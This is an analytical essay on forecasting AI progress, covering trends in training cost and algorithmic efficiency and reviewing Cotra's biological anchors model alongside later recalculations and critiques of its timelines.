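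Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives $310 million for July 2025, and growth of 3.5-fold a year gives $740 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month, is $490 million. For July 2026, the two rates give $740 million and $2.6 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's amortized estimates up to that date and finds that the cost of the most expensive run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to somewhere around $400 million or $500 million. That is closer to the slower projection, though below both. The chart covers only models with a published estimate, so a more expensive run could be missing.

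OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Grok 4's price per operation, it would have cost about $880 million, or about $540 million if OpenAI benefited fully from 15 months of falling chip prices. Cottier and colleagues' forecast of $1 billion by January 2027 therefore looks somewhat too high, by a factor of two at most.

Cottier and colleagues also quoted a bolder forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. They read this as an amortized cost, which would make it too high, because no run in Epoch AI's data had reached $1 billion even two years later. If he meant the price of the hardware, the figure was unremarkable, because the chips and servers for GPT-4 had already cost $800 million.

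### Dearer runs and cheaper results

While the largest training runs became more expensive, the cost of reaching any particular result fell sharply. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) tracked the energy and emissions needed to reach one level of translation quality from 2017 to 2021. A better network trained 4.2 times as fast, and Google's newer chips used 13.7 times less energy, which together cut energy use 57-fold. More efficient datacenters and cleaner electricity brought the total fall in emissions to 747-fold. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data make a model of given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. For example, V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the best openly available model of its kind when it came out and used a tenth of the training compute of the next best, Meta's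 Llama 3.

Both trends follow from the same arithmetic. The cost of a run is the computation it needs divided by the computation that a dollar buys:

- same ability, one year later: a third of the computation, at 1.49 times as much per dollar, costs about 4.5 times less
- largest run, one year later: 5 times the computation, at 1.49 times as much per dollar, costs about 3.4 times more

If the largest training run costs $100 million, two years later a developer can match it for about $5 million, while the new largest run costs about $1.1 billion. Developers spent the savings from efficiency gains, and much more, on better models.

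The cost of using models shows the same split. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models, while the price of running the newest top models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. These are prices for running finished models, so they can't be used to check forecasts of training cost, although people often quote the two together.

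The 4.5-fold annual fall also means that the mistake in cost estimates that matters most is holding methods and chips fixed, as Thompson and colleagues did. This is an error in the rate, so it grows over time. For language models, it passes 20-fold after two years and reaches about 8,000-fold after six. Assuming the wrong setup made Strubell and colleagues' figure 18.7 times too high, and confusing the amortized cost of GPT-4 with its purchase price gives a 20-fold error, but these are errors in the starting level and do not grow.

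## Experiments measuring algorithmic efficiency

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls partly because researchers find ways to use fewer operations. To measure this gain, they take a well-known older model and look for the least training compute needed in each later year to match its performance. Few researchers had done this for neural networks before 2020, so forecasters had to use rates of improvement from other kinds of software.

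### Rates from other software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected rates of algorithmic progress. MIRI (2013), the Berkeley research institute that published the report, defined this progress as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware.

| Area | Progress that Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | Solving times fell about 10% a year |
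| Mixed integer programming (a method for planning problems) | Speed doubled every year on the same hardware |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year, roughly half from faster hardware |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year, roughly half from faster hardware |
| Physics simulations | Roughly half of the gain came from hardware |
| Factoring | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, with hardware's share unclear |
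| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy |

The halving times in the first two rows are more than six years and one year. Grace estimated that overall, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, that means a halving time of two to four years.

She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and report problems where progress is fast, but for neural networks they turned out to be too low. Her machine-learning data consisted of accuracy scores, with no record of the computation used, and the researchers she quoted mostly described plateaus. She also quoted an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the 2012 contest that AlexNet won with 15% error when everyone else had 25%. AI Impacts later added a note to its summary of the report, saying that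 as of 2017 progress in machine learning seemed to have sped up.

### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown made the first long-term measurement for neural networks. They defined AlexNet's level as 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label is among the program's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. They then trained public versions of popular later networks with nearly identical settings and noted the point in training when each one matched AlexNet. They calculated training compute by counting operations, as OpenAI had for AlexNet.

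A pass is one showing of the whole training set. The networks that held the efficiency record at some point improved on AlexNet in different ways:

| Network | Passes needed | Operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times fewer | 2.6 times more | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 times fewer | 1.35 times fewer | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times fewer | 5.5 times fewer | 25-fold |
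| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times fewer | 2 times fewer | 44-fold |

The last saving, spread over seven years, gives the 16-month halving time.

The result depended on small choices. In the standard recipe, the learning rate, which controls how much a network's weights change at each step, drops tenfold after 30 passes through the training data, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass. Hernandez and Brown made the drop gradual, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing the final accuracy. If the total saving had been four times smaller, the halving time would have been about two years. The length of AlexNet's own training mattered less. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have cut the saving from 44-fold to 30-fold, for a halving time of about 17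 months.

They also looked briefly at other tasks, where the compute needed mostly fell faster:

| Task | Saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, from an early neural system | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, from Google's 2016 system | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
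| The video game Dota 2 | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The last two rows each mostly reflect one team improving its own system, so Hernandez and Brown did not treat them as comparable with the others.

In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020), Hernandez and Brown multiplied ShuffleNet's 25-fold saving over AlexNet by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported up to 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. They thought 25 was probably too low for the largest systems, because a measurement that starts from AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods. Similarly, they wrote, a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 Atari-playing program, might have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. They declined to predict whether any of these trends would continue.

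### Faster rates in later data

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to 124 published ImageNet results, instead of retraining models, to estimate how accuracy depended on compute, data and the year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes 16 months, so the two studies do not strictly conflict.

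Their main explanation for the difference was that Hernandez and Brown had chosen an easy target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods save little. They may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, or never get there. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the program's best guess:

| Target accuracy | Halving time in months |
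|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

AlexNet scores about 63%. At that level their own model gives a halving time of seven to eight months, about half the 2020 figure, so the choice of target explains little of the gap. The target has a large effect only near the limit of what current systems can do. Their other explanation, that old networks retrained with modern software benefit from its speed, is also doubtful, because both studies counted operations and faster software doesn't change that count. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in method and from scattered data.

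*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and MIT, gives the standard figure for language models. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compares how well each one predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch's estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year comes from this study. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts for governments, adopted that estimate and projected a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026.

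Extended from 2014 to 2023, the rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, but the data contained no observed gain of even 10,000-fold. Over those nine years, the ends of the interval imply gains of about 200-fold and 3 million-fold. Epoch later updated the data and widened the interval to 1.5–64 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho also accepted the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study had assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

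### Six years at three halving times

Take 30 months as a rate within the range that Grace's report implies, 16 months from Hernandez and Brown, and 8 months from the language-model study. Over six years, or 72 months:

| Halving time | Halvings | Total gain | Compute to match GPT-3 six years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 2.4 | 5.3-fold | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
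| 8 months | 9 | 512-fold | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The last column starts from the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 100. A forecaster who chose the wrong row would be off by that much after six years, even if their forecasts of chips and spending were correct.

One direct comparison supports the faster rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used this comparison to estimate that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every 5 to 12 months.

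### Catching up and moving the frontier

Aaron Scher argued for a much higher rate of progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each of several scores on an index of AI ability, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line to them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. In an average with weights he chose, it fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. His overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

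Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Measuring it would require training models with old methods and today's amounts of compute, and almost nobody pays for those experiments.

Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader. They can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Followers also know that the ability is achievable.

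Scher's trend lines rest on few points, and some are implausible. One falls about 30,000-fold a year, and leaving out that score alone would lower his weighted average from about 60-fold to about 25-fold. Ho points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5¹², or 244 million, if it continued for a year. But Grok 4 may have used far more compute than it needed. Scher's median is less sensitive to such cases, and it roughly agrees with a similar calculation by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and found gains of 2 to 400 times a year in direct comparisons, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho's best guess in 2026, which included training after the main run, was also 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

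Scher's 20-fold and Ho's 10-fold estimates disagree less than they appear to, because their ranges are wide and overlap. Both are well above the older 3-fold estimate, which left out later stages of training such as teaching a model to reason.

The 44-fold saving in 2020 was also a catch-up figure, since it measured the compute needed to match what AlexNet had already done. Hernandez and Brown used it as a stand-in for frontier progress when they calculated effective compute, though they said this part of their paper was more speculative. Anyone who uses a catch-up rate to predict when a new ability will arrive makes the same substitution.

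### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain from individual innovations. They trained small language models, removed innovations one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the models needed. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, an older type of language network. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7-fold, so the gains partly overlapped.

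Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute used in 2017, the saving would be about 77-fold. By extrapolating the curves to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. However, their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they applied the results to runs about 100,000 times larger, at about 10²³ FLOP.

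An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature modern transformer only as much compute as a 1989 image network had used, and the transformer performed poorly.

If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from applying more compute to a few old inventions. A forecaster who multiplies compute growth by a separate efficiency rate assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing, and it might not. Epoch AI's partial answer is that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little. It suspects that better training data explains much of the improvement.

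### Training a model and using it

Efficiency in training and in use can improve at different rates, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats them as separate quantities. Hernandez and Brown found that the two improved at similar rates for image models. By 2017, a network could match AlexNet with one-eighteenth of the operations per photograph, which means the number needed had halved every 15 months. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices that algorithms made a given level of performance about three times cheaper to use each year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

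*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that figure alongside Epoch's 8-month halving time and a guess of 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. One of the three concerns the main training run, one concerns use, and one is an informal estimate by an insider, so they don't independently confirm a single rate. The distinction between training and use matters more for reasoning models, which reach higher scores for the same training compute partly by doing far more computation for each answer. A measure of training compute alone counts that extra computation as an efficiency gain.

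### One benchmark for all of AI

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurement was sound for the question it answered, and its main conclusion, that algorithmic efficiency was improving faster than Moore's law, has held up. Central estimates since then have all put the improvement faster than the 16-month doubling time they found, and they were right that their measurement probably understated progress.

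But the 16-month figure was based on the longest record, and people came to treat it as the rate for AI in general. Ajeya Cotra used it as a starting point for the efficiency rate in her 2020 timeline model, then assumed somewhat slower progress. The translation results in the paper that reported the 16-month figure would have been a better guide to language models. They gave halving times of four and six months, and although they came from only two comparisons, they were closer than the 16-month image result to the 8 months that Epoch later found. Using 16 months instead of 8 for language models underestimates six years of progress by a factor of 23.

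Hernandez and Brown warned against generalizing from their results, because they had measured only tasks that attracted heavy investment and showed clear progress. They thought that the techniques behind the 44-fold efficiency gain might do little for some reasoning tasks. Developers later found other techniques for those tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests, and Epoch estimates a gain of about tenfold on hard science and mathematics questions.

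## Combining the inputs: the biological anchors forecast

Multiplying the trends in price, spending and efficiency gives a rising forecast of effective compute. Predicting a date for human-level AI also requires knowing how much effective compute it needs, which nobody has measured. Several forecasters have estimated this from the human brain, the only working example of human-level intelligence.

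### Dates from the brain's speed

Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI by estimating how many operations per second a brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach, and both predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) collects these dates and rates the approach as surprisingly good for its time. Most of that praise is premature, because Moravec's first prediction was wrong and the other dates have not yet arrived.

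The approach also leaves out the step of producing the software. A computer as fast as a brain can run a program as demanding as the brain, but someone still has to create that program. Ajeya Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one Nvidia GB300 chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at FP16, so a single chip would be enough for human-level AI if speed were the only obstacle.

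### The cost of training a brain-sized model

Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed to train such a system. Her target was transformative AI (TAI), and she asked how much training it would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built most of her estimates from one formula:

training compute = operations per subjective second × seconds per training example × number of examples

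A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.

From earlier research on language models, she assumed that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. She expected a network to perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and how quickly they react. This implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The resulting median was about 22 trillion examples.

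Cotra called the length of one example, the effective horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty. A program that answers customer-service calls learns mostly by predicting the next word, so each example is very short. A program that has to master new skills by itself might need examples that each last months, because it can't tell whether its way of learning works until it has learned something. Cotra considered everything from one subjective second to several years. For the short end, with an average of about 32 seconds:

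10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is close to her median of 10³¹ for short horizons. Compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so day-long examples would need about 2,700 times more.

She made three such estimates, for short, medium and long horizons, and added three based directly on biology. Together these are the six anchors, each with a probability:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Probability |
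|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The operations one brain performs while growing up, raised about 1,000-fold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
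| Evolution | The operations of all animal brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is based on Cotra's estimate that all our ancestors alive at any one time together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, over roughly a billion years. She saw it as close to an upper limit because programs had already learned to recognize objects with far less computation than evolution had needed, and because natural selection was wasteful, with huge populations and noisy signals of success.

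She also lowered the probability that transformative AI would need only as much computation as companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million. If that were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it. She ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP, left the probabilities above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged, and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon one.

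### From a requirement to a year

Cotra then made three forecasts to find out when someone could pay for a training run of the required size:

- **Price.** A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that amount would double every 2.5 years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, and after that it would grow with the economy at 3% a year.
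- **Efficiency.** The compute required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, down to a floor. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, the floor was 100 times below the 2020 level. For the medium-horizon anchor it was 1,000 times below, and for evolution 100,000 times.

In 2025, for example, a developer could buy $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For each year, the model gives the probability that a developer can afford more FLOP than the requirement. Epoch AI lists these probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's own median was 2050.

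These are dates when somebody could afford to train the system. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra treated that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, which might come earlier or later. She had released the report as a draft and, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, described its specific estimates as "very much in flux".

### Scoring the inputs

The table below compares the three forecasts with what happened, using Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4. It includes both rental and amortized costs because Cotra used rental prices, which give costs about twice as high as amortization does.

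| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million amortized, about $1 billion at cloud prices |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 × 10¹⁷ amortized, about 5 × 10¹⁷ at cloud prices |
| Compute of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Halving time of required compute | 2 to 3.5 years | about 8 months |

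Measured by cloud prices, Cotra's forecasts of price and spending were almost exact. Measured by amortized cost, she overestimated spending by a factor of 2 and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy by a factor of 2.5, and the errors nearly cancelled. Either way, she forecast the compute of the largest known training run to within about 20%, five years ahead. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend missed the same run by a factor of 55,000.

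Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 also fit the next data point. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.32-fold a year and spending grows 1.41-fold, training compute rises from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to about 9 × 10²⁶ in October 2026, roughly what GPT-6 Astra used. But one model 15 months later is a weak test. If training compute for frontier language models keeps growing fivefold a year, Cotra's rates will soon be much too slow.

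*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) raised the 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold, because newer chips were 2.5 times as powerful, large companies paid 2.5 times less than the rental price, and programs kept chips busier than Cotra had assumed. With the 2.5-year doubling time unchanged, the new figure implies 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025. That is almost four times what Grok 4's developer got, so the correction made the forecast slightly worse. Other people judged the new figure too low, probably because they compared it with the peak speed of the best-value chips rather than the cost of real training runs.

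The efficiency forecast was the inaccurate one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes her reasoning. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month estimate, and Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, told her that Grace's 2013 results were consistent with 13 to 36 months. She then chose slower rates because she thought researchers could directly improve performance on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction.

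Over the five years to 2025, a two-year halving time gives a 5.7-fold gain, while Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year gives 243-fold. The floors look even worse, because Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor only a 1,000-fold gain for the rest of the century. At threefold a year, that takes a little over six years, so researchers have now about used it up.

Alexander blames the error on the use of AlexNet, an easy target, as the benchmark, but judging by Erdil and Besiroglu's results, this probably explains little of it. Cotra's larger mistake was taking the slow end of an already uncertain range.

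So far, this mistake has had less effect than one might think. The gap between 5.7-fold and 243-fold is 1.6 orders of magnitude, which developers would close in just under four years at the combined growth rate in Cotra's model after 2025, about 2.6-fold a year. Anyone who moves her median forward by 20 years is relying mostly on the as yet untested assumption that fast growth will continue.

### More cautious forecasters

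In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked participants about several of the same inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers of its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, into Cotra's model:

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
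| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of required compute | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | about 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 |

(Cotra's 2.5 years for spending is a long-run figure that includes the slowdown near the ceiling.)

The superforecasters' spending forecast failed almost immediately. GPT-4, released less than five months after the tournament closed, cost $40 million by the lowest estimate, and Grok 4 cost 14 times their figure. Many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had asked how much a company would pay for a model it expected to be enormously valuable. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, however, judged that her figure of $1 billion in 2025 seemed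 too high and that her spending path depended on many assumptions, any of which could turn out wrong.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on efficiency, although they had answered a narrower question about ImageNet. It hardly affected the result, because Hadshar found that slow growth in spending was the largest single reason for the later date. The superforecasters did not believe in the model anyway. With their inputs it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. (The question defined transformative AI by world economic growth of more than 15% in a year.)

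### Davidson's model and the 2025 recalculation

Cotra extended her trends as if AI had no effect on its own development. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor in which AI gradually takes over the work of designing chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up as AI improves. He estimated that an AI system would need 10³⁶ FLOP, with the algorithms of 2022, to do all of the tasks in the economy. Doing 20% of them would take four orders of magnitude less effective compute, and doing 1% would take six orders of magnitude less. With Davidson's settings, full automation would arrive around 2040.

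John Crox recalculated the model in early 2025. He replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, which raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He also lowered the effective compute required for full automation. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024, with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson had assumed.

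| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's overall conclusion was around 2030, after allowing for a conservative scenario of 2035 and an aggressive one of 2026.

Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's own runs, however, those numbers account for about half of the change. The rest depends on the 2.5% figure, which moved the date further than the growth rates did, and which Crox himself called hard to ground in evidence.

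### One requirement at different growth rates

Alexander's review contains a different pair of growth rates. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency. (The two figures of 3.6 measure different things.) Crox had put the expected rate at 2.5. The two men nearly agree about efficiency, so the difference must lie in training compute:

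- Crox used the settings of Davidson's model, in which the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%. That gives 1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 ≈ 1.9-fold a year. Efficiency adds a factor of about 1.25, for a total of 2.4, and the model's very slow gains in hardware bring it to about 2.5.
- Alexander put expected efficiency gains at 30% a year. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves 2.8-fold growth in training compute.

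Alexander counted the falling price of computing as a separate factor, while hardware hardly improves in Crox's version. Multiplying Crox's 1.9 by a normal yearly gain in price-performance, 1.3 to 1.4, gives 2.5 to 2.7, which closes most of the gap. This adjusted figure is also close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra's settings imply after 2025.

The choice between 2.5 and 3.6 is worth eight years. The next calculation starts from GPT-3 in May 2020 and asks when effective compute would reach Cotra's medium-horizon requirement at a constant rate:

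3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 10¹¹, or 11 orders of magnitude
at 2.5-fold a year: 11 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 28 years

The same calculation for other rates and requirements gives these years:

| Requirement, 2020 methods | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 2039 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2056 | 2046 | 2034 |

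For the medium-horizon anchor, the faster rate makes the forecast date 9 or 17 years earlier, depending on which old rate is right. Disagreements about the anchors also matter less at the faster rate. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, which takes 17 years to cover at the slowest rate and 7 at the fastest.

The fast rate can't last indefinitely, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolated the growth in training costs, about threefold a year, and found that in 2032 the most expensive run would pass Cotra's spending ceiling of $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021. The 2031 date in the table therefore falls just before spending would reach that ceiling, and the 2034 date falls after it.

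Cotra's own model does not use constant rates, and its floors on required compute matter more than Alexander's review suggests. Alexander writes that correcting the efficiency rate alone would have brought her forecast very close to present expectations. But for the medium-horizon anchor, the compute required can never fall below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which developers could afford in about 2044 on her price and spending paths. If efficiency improves threefold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the requirement reaches this floor in 2026 instead of 2040, but developers still cannot afford it until about 2044. Removing the floor as well brings the date forward to about 2032. Anyone who had changed only the halving time in her spreadsheet would have seen little change in the most heavily weighted anchor, and might have concluded that efficiency was unimportant.

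### Objections to the model

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that for all its detail, the model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement becomes affordable, even a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the efficiency forecast, which turned out to be wrong, depended on a single paper about image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, which turned out to matter little, but right that one or two weakly supported numbers could decide the result.

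Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made a related criticism that Cotra had given the training requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for the price halving time and for efficiency. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from February 2022, makes the same point about all three forecasts. Cotra had herself called these numbers "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the requirement, but the final probabilities did not reflect that doubt, so they were too confident, as Hobbhahn said. Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2031, and a model that treated the rate as uncertain would have given early dates a probability much higher than 8%.

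Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method. He did not believe anyone could work out how much compute an artificial system would need from facts about brains, genomes or evolution, because AI developers would not be building brains. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no efficiency trend could capture, just as no amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900, before anyone knew how to build one. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first, so the forecast date should be earlier.

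In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date of transformative AI. This is a reasonable defence of the anchors, but less so of the 2050 median, which Cotra had offered as a best guess and which policymakers and grant-makers quoted as one.

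In his 2026 review, Alexander granted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner, but thought Cotra's reasoning had held up better. Progress had come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He also argued that the strange anchors did no harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the result. The calculation above supports the second claim, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a date within a decade of Cotra's median.

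A critic who replied to Alexander argued that a forecast isn't trustworthy just because its extremes cancel out. The critic compared it to an economist forecasting growth of 2.5%, with a low scenario in which Christ returns and a high one in which aliens share their technology. Even if these extremes balance, nobody would trust the middle of the forecast. The critic also explained that rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. But this holds only when every guess has some connection to the truth, which the critic denied for an anchor that consists mostly of the computation done by nematode worms.

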